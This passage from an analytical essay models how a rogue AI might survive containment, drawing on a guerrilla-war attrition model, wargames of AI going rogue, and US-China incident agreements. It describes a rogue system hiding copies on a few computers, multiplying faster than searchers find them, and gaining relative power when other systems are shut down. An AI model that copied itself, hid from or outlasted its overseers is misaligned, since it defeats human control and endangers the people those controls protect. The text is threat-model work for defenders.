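Hiding makes a force much harder to destroy completely. MacKay describes a model of guerrilla war by Seymour Deitchman in which the guerrillas can aim at the state's soldiers, but the state must fire blindly into the areas where guerrillas may be. If R is the number of guerrillas, S the size of the state's force and h a measure of how easily it finds them, then

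dR/dt = −hRS.

Each search finds fewer guerrillas as fewer remain. If the state's force stays about the same size, the number of guerrillas halves at regular intervals instead of reaching zero at a definite time. By the same rule, a rogue system with a million copies would go through about 20 halvings before one copy was left.

Copies can also multiply. If they do so at rate g, their number grows when g is greater than hS and shrinks when g is less. A power that searches too slowly never clears them, even if it is much stronger. But surviving this way gives the rogue no control unless it can turn the copies into usable strength.

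*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a wargame in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, whose outcome depended on this difference. After a system went rogue, the players took several months to shut down the world's AI servers. By then the system was hiding on a few computers. Most players concluded that they had lost, because they expected it to outwit everyone and rebuild its power.

That conclusion depends on how capable the players imagined the system to be. They judged its prospects at the end of the game but did not play out its recovery. The game is better evidence that a slow shutdown can miss a few copies than that a few copies are enough to win.

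### What the powers could do beforehand

Each power has a selfish reason to remove the rogue before a war. Two equal powers each win 48 percent of the time with the rogue present and 50 percent without it. One of them could give up as much as 7.5 percent of its strength to remove the rogue and still be no worse off. If it gave up that much, its rival would lose no strength and gain almost 4 percentage points, so each would rather the other removed the rogue.

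An agreement to share the losses from removing the rogue would solve this problem. If both powers gave up the same proportion of their strength, the balance between them would not change, and each would gain 2 percentage points. They would not need to settle their other disputes. Even if war were certain, an agreement that led them to remove the rogue first about half the time would bring the rogue's chance of winning back down to its share.

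Such an agreement has to exist before the crisis, since two governments that suspect each other of an attack are unlikely to negotiate one in time. In all four of RAND's exercises, the players said cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI and a back channel set up in advance would help. Smith and colleagues also list measures the players considered worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting critical infrastructure.

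The United States and China took a first step in September, when they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two countries are meant to share testing methods through a new dialogue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

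A warning channel is far from an agreement to act together. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of 17 November, public statements left out who would staff the channel, which incidents the two sides must report and what either should do after an alert. Without shared answers, a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

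Removing a rogue system early also does much less damage. Once it has spread beyond the computers that its developer can switch off, the remaining options are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue. The first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect. A country at war might also see a pulse over its territory as a nuclear attack.

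Because a small rogue is rarely anyone's main danger, early removal may need to be a fixed duty, regardless of how threatening the system looks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. This resembles targeting the strongest opponent, and on its own it would give a minor rogue the same protection as C. The paper also proposes measures aimed at weaker actors, including tracking advanced chips and securing model weights against theft.

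Tracking chips, securing weights and making a rogue less attractive to host would also limit how fast it could grow during a crisis. In the scenario with Agent-4, the United States offers 15 percent of its AI computing power to countries that let inspectors search their data centres for the rogue. Many accept, though more than a dozen do not.

A general shutdown could make things worse if it missed the rogue. If the powers switched off 90 percent of their computing power while a rogue with 2 percent of the total kept running in secret, the rogue's share of what was still running would rise to 17 percent. The powers could switch their machines back on, but until then they would have fewer systems searching for it. In the Washington wargame, the players had unplugged every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue.
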